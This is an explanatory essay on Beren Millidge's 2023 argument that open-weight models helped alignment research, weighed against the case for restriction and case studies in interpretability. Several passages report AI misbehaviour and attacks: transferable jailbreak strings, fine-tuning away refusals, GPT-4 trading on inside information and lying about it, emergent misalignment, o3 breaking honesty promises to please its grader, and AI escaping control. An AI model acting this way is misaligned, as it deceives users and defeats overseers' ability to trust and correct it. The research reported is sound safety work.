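# Beren Millidge on how open-weight models served alignment research

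## Millidge, Conjecture and the case for keeping models closed

"Open source AI has been vital for alignment" is an essay that the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge published on his blog on 5 November 2023. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Millidge argued that almost every public release of an AI model until then had helped this work more than it had added to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. He expected this to remain true as long as freely available models stayed well behind the leading companies' models.

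Many alignment researchers disagreed. By Millidge's account, they thought releasing models publicly harmed humanity's chances of survival, and they pressed AI companies to stop and governments to suppress such releases. Until May 2023, Millidge himself was head of research at Conjecture, a London alignment company with very strict rules on disclosure. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier helped release some of the largest open models of their day.

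### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus some fairly ordinary code to run it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until together they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training a leading model at $10–100 million, which few organisations can afford. Running a finished model costs far less, and anyone who has the weights can write the necessary code or have a chatbot write it.

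An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and other people use it through a product or an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. API users cannot see the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. They can change the weights only through whatever fine-tuning (further training that changes an existing model's behaviour) the developer offers. The developer can filter requests, inspect the data customers submit for fine-tuning, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model.

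In 2023 Millidge and most other people called open-weight models "open source", a software term that fits them only loosely. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, and very little meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition. Licences can be restrictive too. Meta described its Llama 2 model as open source, but the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's outputs to train other language models. Seger and colleagues set licences aside when they assessed risk, because somebody planning serious harm will not worry about breaching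 one. They counted a model as open if its architecture and trained weights were public.

A developer cannot take back a model after releasing it. The weights of a large model usually fit into less than 256 gigabytes, and people can copy and share them without leaving a trace. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them publicly a week later. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

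### From Conjecture to Zyphra

Millidge earned a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, then worked at Oxford on how the brain learns. According to his CV, he was at Conjecture from September 2022 to May 2023, where he managed four full-time researchers and two interns. They worked mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and did early work on sparse autoencoders, which separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, with three others. He helped with its first fundraising and hiring, then left in July to start Zyphra, a company in Palo Alto, as co-founder and chief scientist.

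Zyphra releases open-weight models. On its current website, it describes its aim as "open superintelligence" and says that open models give people the freedom to understand, customise and own the AI they use. That wording dates from 2026 and may not match how the founders spoke in 2023. Still, when Millidge published his defence of open models, he had been a founder of Zyphra for about four months, and the company would come to depend on such models. The essay does not mention Zyphra. His stake is relevant, but it doesn't show whether his argument is right, and there is no evidence that it led him to make the argument. Millidge himself said his opinion had shifted slowly over the year.

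### Conjecture's disclosure policy

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 as a for-profit company and raised roughly $10 million from venture investors. In July 2022 the company published its secrecy rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An "infohazard" is information that does harm by spreading. The policy deals with infohazards that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Conjecture expected its staff to produce such information, because people who study how models work in order to control them also accidentally find ways to improve them.

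Under the policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project and only members of agreed groups about a private one, while anyone may know about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts out secret. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. The policy's examples of breaches include leaking code that trains networks faster. They even include letting outsiders learn that Conjecture uses an already published technique to speed up training, because this would draw attention to the technique.

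Part of the reasoning is that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of thirty people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and people leak independently, the chance that all thirty keep them is about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it falls to 4 per cent. The other part is that disclosure cannot be undone, and Conjecture told its staff to assume there were "no take-back-sies" once they had made something public.

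None of this is a position on whether other people should release model weights, which the policy does not cover. Early in the company's life, Leahy said in answer to a question that Conjecture would not publish its own models by default, but might do so case by case after asking outside alignment researchers. He added that the company did not object to publishing as such, but wanted each disclosure to be a deliberate decision.

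Millidge's essay never mentions Conjecture or its policy. The two positions differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. At Conjecture, someone had to make the case for each disclosure. Millidge thought the case for releasing model weights was already made, and that opponents had to show the harm, at least while open models stayed behind the leading ones. Conjecture's policy also covered new training techniques, which can advance the leading models in a way that releasing the weights of last year's model cannot.

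### Leahy's change of position

Leahy's own history reflects that distinction. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was then withholding for fear of misuse. He planned to publish his full-size version, but others persuaded him not to, and he released it only in November, a week after OpenAI released the original. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Black and Leo Gao, as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, in the open. The group later published GPT-Neo, GPT-J and, in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open language model.

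EleutherAI gave its reasons in a June 2021 blog post, *why release a large language model*. Some safety research, especially interpretability, needs the weights of large models, it argued, and researchers without much money had no other way to get them. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size were evidently safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived. Holding back a copy would also achieve little. EleutherAI reckoned that more than 99 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and showed that simply scaling up a known design worked. Any well-funded group could then build its own model, and several already had. But if EleutherAI ever had a model of truly unprecedented size, say a quadrillion parameters (individual weights), it would not release it, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

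In 2023 two anonymous critics of Conjecture cited Leahy's changes of position in a long attack on the company. They wrote that he had moved from planning a release to delaying it, then to championing open models, and then to one of the most restrictive disclosure policies at any AI company. They doubted that the latest position would last, because the policy had no legal force and Leahy or the company's owners could drop it. In a later comment they added that no substantial new evidence had prompted the switch, and that a cynic might notice that each position had earned him credit with his colleagues at the time, first at EleutherAI and then among a more cautious group. They found Leahy's arguments for publishing EleutherAI's models plausible, but they were confident that sufficiently capable models should stay closed.

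Some readers objected that people should change their minds, and that treating a change of mind as a character flaw would teach others to hide theirs. Conjecture's leadership called the piece a hit job and complained that it made a nuanced judgement about small open models look rash. Leahy said more than once that his beliefs had not shifted much. He said that EleutherAI under him had never held that everything should be public. It released particular models for particular reasons, would not release one that advanced the state of the art, and had kept some discoveries to itself. He said Conjecture was stricter partly because a company can enforce secrecy in a way that an open group of volunteers cannot.

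The documents support Leahy on substance. The limit already existed in 2021, a year before Conjecture's policy, and GPT-NeoX-20B came out after he had co-founded Conjecture, so the periods of openness and secrecy overlapped. In the company's early months, its founders still defended the EleutherAI releases, arguing that access to weights would help interpretability and alignment more than it would hasten dangerous AI. But the critics have a point about the default, because EleutherAI existed to publish models while Conjecture published them only by exception. Leahy explained this difference mostly when people asked.

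Leahy later said little in public about open weights. In its 2023 reply to critics, Conjecture named as its main concern the few laboratories deliberately building superintelligence, recommended a ban on doing so, and said that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, a closed model. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI. He and Millidge held similar views in 2023 about where the greatest danger lay, since Millidge also attributed most of the existential risk to the large laboratories.

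### The argument for restriction

A careful, detailed case against open weights comes from another source, a paper by Seger and colleagues. Most of its lead writers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the level at which the most extreme risks begin. But they expected that "highly capable" models would soon perform a broad range of mental tasks as well as people or better. They argued that some of those models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

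The argument starts with two safeguards that depend on the developer controlling the weights: training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters around it. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Trained refusals take more work to undo, but someone with roughly a graduate course in machine learning can fine-tune a model to restore abilities its developer suppressed. Adding new dangerous abilities is harder because it takes suitable data and more computing power. Safety tests on a closed model therefore do not carry over once the model is public. A tester would have to consider what the model could become after hostile fine-tuning, which is much harder to put limits on.

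Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, even though the researchers had no access to their weights. The result also supports openness, since outsiders found a flaw in commercial products by studying open models. Seger and colleagues thought the risk outweighed this benefit because flaws in AI models are hard to repair. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to favour defenders, who find a bug, fix it and distribute the fix. With AI models, researching weaknesses is slow and expensive, the remedies are rarely straightforward, and no one can make sure that they reach the copies already in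 circulation.

Seger and colleagues worried most about models helping with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They gave tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples of "extreme" harm. The evidence at the time was mostly forecasts. They relied on a statement by Anthropic, made after tests with biosecurity experts, that models without safeguards could speed up attempts to misuse biology. Anthropic thought the effect was "likely small today" and expected it to become serious within two or three years.

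EleutherAI's point about futility challenges this case, and the paper's own figures partly support it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. If costs fall tenfold in about two years, keeping weights closed does little more than delay access to equally powerful models. Seger and colleagues could accept that because they wanted a delay. They thought a model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

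They also argued that other methods could provide many of the benefits of openness. Developers could release a model in stages and watch for problems, or give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get while keeping the weights on the company's servers. That would avoid a leak like LLaMA's, which happened after approved researchers received the weights themselves. They suggested democratic oversight of decisions about who controls AI, and liability, licensing and fines for companies that would not assess the risks voluntarily. They admitted that the alternatives have shortcomings. An obvious one for alignment research is that the developer chooses who gets access, while Millidge was counting on thousands of students and hobbyists whom no company would vet.

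Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier", which refers to the most advanced models at any given moment, because, they pointed out, a model can fall behind the frontier and still be capable of great harm. Their threshold for danger was therefore absolute, whereas Millidge's confidence rested on a relative measure, the gap between open models and the best closed ones.

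## Millidge's argument for open weights

Millidge's argument starts from a view about what will solve alignment. He expected a long run of practical improvements, which people would find by trying things out on real models, and thought a breakthrough in theory much less likely. The argument has five premises:

1. Hands-on experiment, more than theory, will solve alignment.
2. Experiments of this kind need a model's weights and the freedom to change them.
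3. Most of the people able to do them work outside the leading AI companies and can get weights only from open releases.
4. Outsiders' projects differ from one another more than the companies' projects do, so together they try more ideas.
5. Capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, depends less on open weights, because companies can do it on their own models and have commercial reasons to.

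Millidge concluded that restricting releases slows alignment more than it slows capabilities, and called it "a unilateral disarmament of alignment". To show that releases had also been good for humanity, he also relied on the premise that no language model of 2023 could cause an existential catastrophe, so releasing one added little to that risk. He left out the opportunity cost of working on open models, which he thought was hard to quantify.

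### The case for outside researchers

To support the first two premises, Millidge pointed to methods already in use. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to find what information they contain. In activation addition, they add chosen numbers to the activations while the model runs to steer its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they preferred. Researchers can't use any of these methods through an API that only accepts and returns text.

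Millidge went further and wrote that almost nothing can be done to align a model through such an API. That is roughly true of changing a model, but much safety research involves finding out how a model behaves. Seger and colleagues wrote that alignment and interpretability research need extensive access, but that open release "is not necessary for all safety research". For example, Apollo Research, which Millidge had helped found, tested GPT-4 without having its weights. According to *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* (2023), a newsletter from the week of his essay, Apollo showed that GPT-4 would engage in insider trading in a simulated environment, without any instruction to do so, and then lie about it to its user. Apollo could not have used the same access to find the cause inside the model.

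Millidge's third premise is that universities and the open-source community had many times more people capable of alignment research than the labs had working on it. He guessed that even the largest labs each had no more than 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, which would make a few hundred in all. He accepted that lab researchers might achieve more per head, but greater numbers can make up for that. If, hypothetically, 300 people worked on alignment inside the labs and 3,000 outside, the outsiders would match the labs' output if each were a tenth as productive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists a larger pool of people who can study and test a model among the benefits of open weights. However, many hobbyists who download a model just want a better chatbot, and Millidge didn't estimate how many of the people capable of alignment research were doing it.

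Variety matters because nobody knows which ideas will work. Millidge argued that labs organise research into large team projects and follow one another's work closely, while doctoral students and hobbyists pursue many different ideas. If ten independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of producing something useful, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. If all ten pursue the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 per cent. Real projects fall between these cases, and outsiders may be less independent than Millidge implied, since by his own account much of their work used GPT-2 and Llama. He added in a footnote that labs can exploit a successful idea much faster than outsiders can.

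### A ban from 2019

To show how much alignment research owed to open releases, Millidge imagined that a decree in 2019 had banned them for new large models. The last big open language model would have been BERT, which Google released in 2018. There would have been no GPT-2, no Llama and no Stable Diffusion.

Some research would have continued. People had already done a surprising amount of interpretability on BERT, especially probing, and could have tried RLHF on it. They could also have kept studying image-recognition networks, as in what Millidge called Chris Olah's "original work on InceptionV4". Olah's network was InceptionV1. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) sorted the neurons in its first five layers into groups such as edge detectors and texture detectors. The error doesn't affect Millidge's argument, because Google had published both networks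 well before 2019. The example supports his argument more than he noticed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues worked at OpenAI when they published *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced this way of tracing algorithms through a network's connections, so even researchers at a leading lab were using a network that another company had released.

Millidge thought the losses without open-weight models would have been much larger. They would have included almost all recent interpretability work on language models, including work on sparse autoencoders, to which groups smaller than Anthropic had contributed. Researchers would probably not have discovered that the internal representations of these models have a regular geometry and are easy to manipulate. Outsiders would also not have had the eight months since Llama's release to experiment with RLHF, which until then had been almost entirely confined to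 the big labs. He said these experiments had produced several notable improvements but did not name any.

The thought experiment assumes that nothing would have replaced the missing models, which is doubtful for the small ones. OpenAI had released the weights of its first GPT in 2018. That model also generates text and is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so researchers could have used it for much of the work they did on small GPT-2 models. They could also have trained their own models, as Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2, since the imagined decree banned only releases. But they could not have shared these models, so each group would have studied its own, and no other group could have checked its findings on the same network. Few students could have paid to train a model the size of GPT-3.

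Supervised access is the other possible substitute. *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* contains a proposal to let researchers study closed models as they study open ones, starting with an inventory of the access each kind of safety research requires. This substitute did not exist in 2023, when, according to the newsletter, models were either entirely open or "pure black boxes", although a ban might have pushed companies to build it. The thought experiment therefore gives something like an upper limit on the loss. The true loss would have been much lower for work on small models, but Millidge's estimate looks about right for work on models the size of Llama, unless companies had given researchers access to their closed models.

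### Overhangs and the value of delay

An overhang is an ability that a model has but that nobody has yet drawn out or used. Critics of open release worry that thousands of people will explore a public model at once and find its dangerous abilities much sooner than if the model were closed. Millidge replied that once an overhang exists, somebody will exploit it sooner or later, so the mistake is creating it. He compared the critics' position to security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a computer system by hoping that nobody learns how it works.

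This is the weakest of his replies. Even if exploitation is certain, delaying it helps if people use the time to prepare. Security researchers reject secrecy as a permanent defence, but they routinely keep a newly discovered flaw quiet for weeks or months while the vendor writes a fix. The developer of a closed model can similarly use a delay to add filters or withdraw the model.

Exploitation may not be certain either. A commenter on the forum post *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* thought that leading labs might well hold back from a risky step, for example if they could not trust a new model design that an AI had produced, but did not expect the same caution from the open-source community. Elsewhere in his essay, Millidge wrote that open models could become dangerous if they came close to the frontier while large overhangs remained, because heavy use and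 tinkering might then let an open model improve much faster than closed ones.

He would have done better to answer that if the models of 2023 were too weak to cause a catastrophe, it was useful to discover their hidden abilities early, before companies built stronger models with the same abilities. That answer becomes weaker as open models improve.

### Proliferation and capabilities research

Some alignment researchers hope that a single well-aligned AI, which they call a singleton, will gain enough power to keep all others in check. Millidge accepted that the spread of powerful models would make a singleton harder to achieve, and he welcomed this. He thought a singleton would be safe only if the company that built it was extremely competent and chose values that were good for everybody, and he was sceptical of both. He also thought no one would gain a decisive lead unless an AI improved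 itself so fast that it left every rival behind, which he considered unlikely. If progress was slower, he worried more about how people would fare in an economy that no longer needed their labour.

Readers who share his forecast will find this persuasive, but he did little to defend the forecast. His reply also leaves out the worry that nobody can enforce safeguards on a public model, which applies with or without a singleton. According to *AI 37 Moving Too Fast*, a version that will do whatever its user wants appears two days after a model's release.

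Another objection is that open models draw people into machine learning and make capabilities research easier. Millidge accepted that this happens but thought people exaggerated it relative to the benefit for alignment. Companies have a direct financial incentive to train bigger models and can test new designs and datasets on their own. Most people building products need only an API. Alignment researchers have less money and usually need the weights, so restricting access to weights hurts them more.

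Millidge was probably right that open weights helped alignment research more than capabilities research. Published weights are the end result of training, which is what interpretability researchers study, but they reveal little about how to train a better model. However, the two kinds of research overlap. RLHF, which Millidge counted as alignment, also helped turn raw language models into products people would pay for. Public access to Stable Diffusion led to ControlNet, which gives users much finer control over the images they generate. Interpretability can also produce capability gains by accident, as Conjecture feared. Millidge's conclusion could still hold if alignment gained more than capabilities did, but he measured neither gain.

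### Whether GPT-2 would have been enough

Millidge doubted that alignment researchers could have found enough to study in GPT-2 without needing ever stronger models, but he admitted that one could make a case for it. He came close to the people he was arguing against when he suspected that, if there were no coordination problems, the best course would be to pause at around the level of GPT-3. He thought such a model clearly could not threaten humanity's survival, yet it seemed "a useful microcosm of true AGI". People could learn most of what they could from it and then move slowly to stronger models. Three years after GPT-3 appeared, he thought this learning was still in its early stages. He blamed the big labs for not waiting, since open models had not gone far beyond GPT-3.

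The remark weakens his case for further releases. If researchers could still learn from models at the level of GPT-3 for years, they could have continued with the open models they already had, and each new release would have added less. Seger and colleagues thought interpretability was still some way from benefiting much from the release of the most capable models. Millidge's best answer is that the labs kept developing new models. Methods that work on an old model may fail on a new one, and outsiders can find that out only if the models they study keep up to some extent with those the labs are developing.

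### Misuse and existential risk

Millidge accepted that open models would help some people do harm, for example by assisting with scams and propaganda or teaching people how to commit crimes. But he saw these as larger versions of threats that societies had always dealt with, and expected existing laws and regulators to control them tolerably well. He thought existential risk came mainly from "coherent agency from misaligned agents", meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals against humanity's interests, without meaningful human oversight. He compared them to a new intelligent species competing with ours. The language models of 2023 were easy to control and did not act like this, so the worst they could do was enable misuse, which he considered "almost certainly not existential".

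*Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar distinction. It recommends acting in advance only against threats where waiting for the first warning would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a threat, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but criminal hacking with open-weight models is not.

Biological weapons fit badly into Millidge's scheme. An engineered pandemic would be misuse, but courts and regulators could do little once it had begun. *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* contains a forecast that models of the GPT-5 level would pose a serious biological threat if companies released them without precautions or with open weights. Misuse can also lead to the other danger, since somebody might deliberately set an AI agent free. Even if Millidge's argument is sound, it concerns alignment and human survival, and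 a government would also have to weigh harms that fall far short of extinction, which can still be good reasons to keep a model closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

### When he would change his mind

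Millidge said at the start of the essay that his opinion depended on roughly the same situation continuing as in 2023, with open models that "trail the capabilities of the leading labs by a significant margin". He did not say how large the margin had to be, in months or by any other measure.

Millidge thought either of two situations would make open release harmful on balance. In the first, open models are "pushing the capabilities frontier directly", outcompeting the leading labs' models and moving into areas the labs have not already explored. In the second, the open-source community releases code for producing capable agents that "can escape their human users and survive independently on the internet". He thought the labs would probably have even more capable agents by then, perhaps under firmer control. The risks of open release would be "extremely obvious", and he would favour controlling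 it directly.

The proviso and the first condition do not quite match. If open models nearly caught up with the best closed ones without overtaking them, the significant margin would be gone, but the first condition would still not be met. Millidge's remark about overhangs suggests he would worry in that case, though he did not list it as a reason to change his mind.

The second condition takes effect only after somebody has released the code, when it is too late to take it back. Waiting for the first warning is also a mistake with a danger like an AI escaping human control, according to the test in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. To act in time, governments and developers would need to measure how close open models were to this ability before each release, and Millidge did not suggest how.

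## How much alignment research depended on open weights

Millidge claimed that without open releases, alignment would have lost almost all its recent interpretability work on language models. Testing this claim means checking what access particular studies needed and where else the researchers could have got it, because a study can use an open-weight model without depending on it. The researchers might have trained a small model themselves, used an API, or worked with the company that owned a closed model. Two of Millidge's own studies, both from his time at Conjecture, differed in how much they depended on open weights.

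### Reading the weights of GPT-2

In 2022 Millidge and Sid Black looked for meaning in the weights of GPT-2 medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. A model stores its weights in matrices, large tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix M into three simpler ones:

M = USV

U and V contain directions, and S contains a number for each direction that measures how strongly the matrix acts along it. Millidge and Black multiplied each of the strongest directions by the matrix GPT-2 uses to turn its internal vectors into words, which gave them a list of the words most closely tied to each direction. In one component of a late layer, the words for one direction related to writing, those for another to recordings, and those for a third to social media.

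They labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours. In the later layers, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the 50 strongest directions had a clear theme, while in the earliest layers most had none. Random matrices produced no themes. Deleting a direction from the weights changed the model's predictions of related words a lot and its predictions of other words only a little. When two directions are almost equally strong, a little noise can mix them, so some of the labelled directions may be arbitrary blends. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, still applies the approach to a model's weights, as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less compute.

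This study needed only the model's weights, which no ordinary API returns. GPT-2 was free, and Millidge and Black published a notebook that let readers repeat the analysis on it. They also relied on a closed model, GPT-3, to suggest labels for far more directions than they could label themselves.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The other study introduced a method that many interpretability researchers went on to use. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition: the model represents more features (concepts or patterns it has learned to detect) than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to recover those directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe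 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. Each word or word fragment gives one vector, x. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, x contains 512 numbers.
2. Compute c = ReLU(Mx + b). The autoencoder learns the matrix M and the vector b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, c, is usually longer than x, and each of its entries gives the strength of one possible feature.
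3. Rebuild the activations from the features: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … Each f is a row of M and represents the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust M and b to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, and repeat over millions of vectors.

The loss has two parts. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity loss is the sum of the entries of c multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from only a few features. Suppose that α is 1 and a single feature has to rebuild the number 2. An exact answer gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, but an answer of 1.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The sparsity loss therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong its features are, a known flaw of this design.

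An API that accepts and returns only text cannot supply a model's activations, and nobody can work them out from the text, because many different activations lead to the same words. Researchers also need to change activations to check whether they have labelled a feature correctly. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded to apostrophes, and when they removed it, the model became less likely to write the "s" that often follows one.

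### Where sparse autoencoders came from

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge presented the method in 2022 in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They first built artificial data from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and found that the autoencoder recovered nearly all of the features if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Then they tried it on a six-layer language model that they had trained themselves on Wikipedia text, rather than on an open-weight model. They could not tell whether the method had worked on the language model, because the results looked so different from those on the artificial data.

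Conjecture kept the code private. Outsiders reproduced the result on artificial data and published their own code in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Sharkey later guessed that the report had sped up this line of interpretability research by 0.1 to 4 months. So one of the advances Millidge's essay credits to open models began with a published idea and a model that researchers built themselves.

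Open weights mattered at the next step because Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, worked outside the large labs. They used two Pythia models that EleutherAI had released, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 describe each feature, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict when the feature would be active. The features scored higher than single neurons and directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost vanished in the last one.

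They also tested the features on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model has to complete with the name of the other person in the story. By copying feature values from a sentence with a different name, they could change the model's prediction with fewer and smaller edits than the main older method needed.

Anthropic reached similar results at almost the same time without open weights. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons that the company had trained itself. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and examined 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. Most of these features had a much clearer meaning than the neurons. They did rely on open data, because they had trained the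 model on the Pile, EleutherAI's published text collection.

Outsiders could probably have afforded to train a one-layer model too, and perhaps one the size of Pythia-70M, so this research would have continued without open weights, but more slowly. Larger models are harder to replace. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Very few people outside a big company could train such a model or its autoencoders.

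*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders are broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

### Activation addition

To steer a model by activation addition, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran it on two contrasting prompts and recorded the activations at the same layer each time. They subtracted one set from the other, multiplied the difference by a number c that sets the strength, and added the result to the activations for a new prompt:

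h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h stands for the ordinary activations, h₊ and h₋ for those of the two contrasting prompts, and h′ for the steered activations, from which the model continues its computation. With "Love" and "Hate" as the contrasting prompts, GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection instead of the insult it produced without steering. The method worked best in the middle layers.

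Someone with only an API could get kinder text by asking for it, but could not have discovered that a model represents love and hate in a way that lets simple addition and subtraction of activations move it from one to the other. A tiny home-made model would have been a poor substitute, because a model has to write fluently before anyone can judge whether steering changed its tone and left its other abilities intact. Turner and colleagues also tested OPT, an open model from Meta. Of the early studies, this one best supports Millidge, because the researchers needed to read and change activations in fairly large models, and open releases were the practical way to do it.

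### Emergent misalignment

Later work has often combined open and closed models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. One of these models was GPT-4o, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, so the discovery did not require open weights.

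Open models made it easier to find out how general the effect was. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that fine-tuning can use, was enough to produce it.

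Explaining the effect takes still more access. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which suggests why narrow training affects answers outside its subject. A customer of a fine-tuning API sees only the model's answers and could not have made either finding.

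### AI researchers working on open models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research fixes for ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and compared scores. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

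A method's score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. A method that raised a model's good behaviour from 40 per cent of the time to 70 per cent, for example, closed half the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers, 28 in all, had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' top method beat the best of those ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got a single attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

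Chen and Kirchner were at Anthropic, which could presumably have used small models of its own. They used public models and published their code, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor and an API account could repeat the work.

The study is also relevant to two of Millidge's premises. He relied on the large number of people outside the labs, but an agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If agents take over this kind of work, computing budgets will matter more than headcount. He also valued outsiders for the variety of their ideas. The agents' methods varied little on some problems (98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique), and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between variety and progress, though this may hold only for failures that already have good tests. Outsiders can also use the same agents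 through an API, and they would then need open models more than before, for the agents to train.

### What open weights could not provide

Some of the most important alignment questions concern how the leading models come to behave as they do, and open releases don't answer them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied whether training teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task even when that required dishonesty, and the other described the opposite. The more the two copies differed in behaviour, the more the model was following what it believed the grader rewarded.

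They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's honesty therefore came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader as training went on.

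The study was a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, and it would have been very hard to do without OpenAI, because the comparison required earlier versions of o3 that an ordinary release of the weights would not have included. Open weights had a supporting role. Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and found that a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

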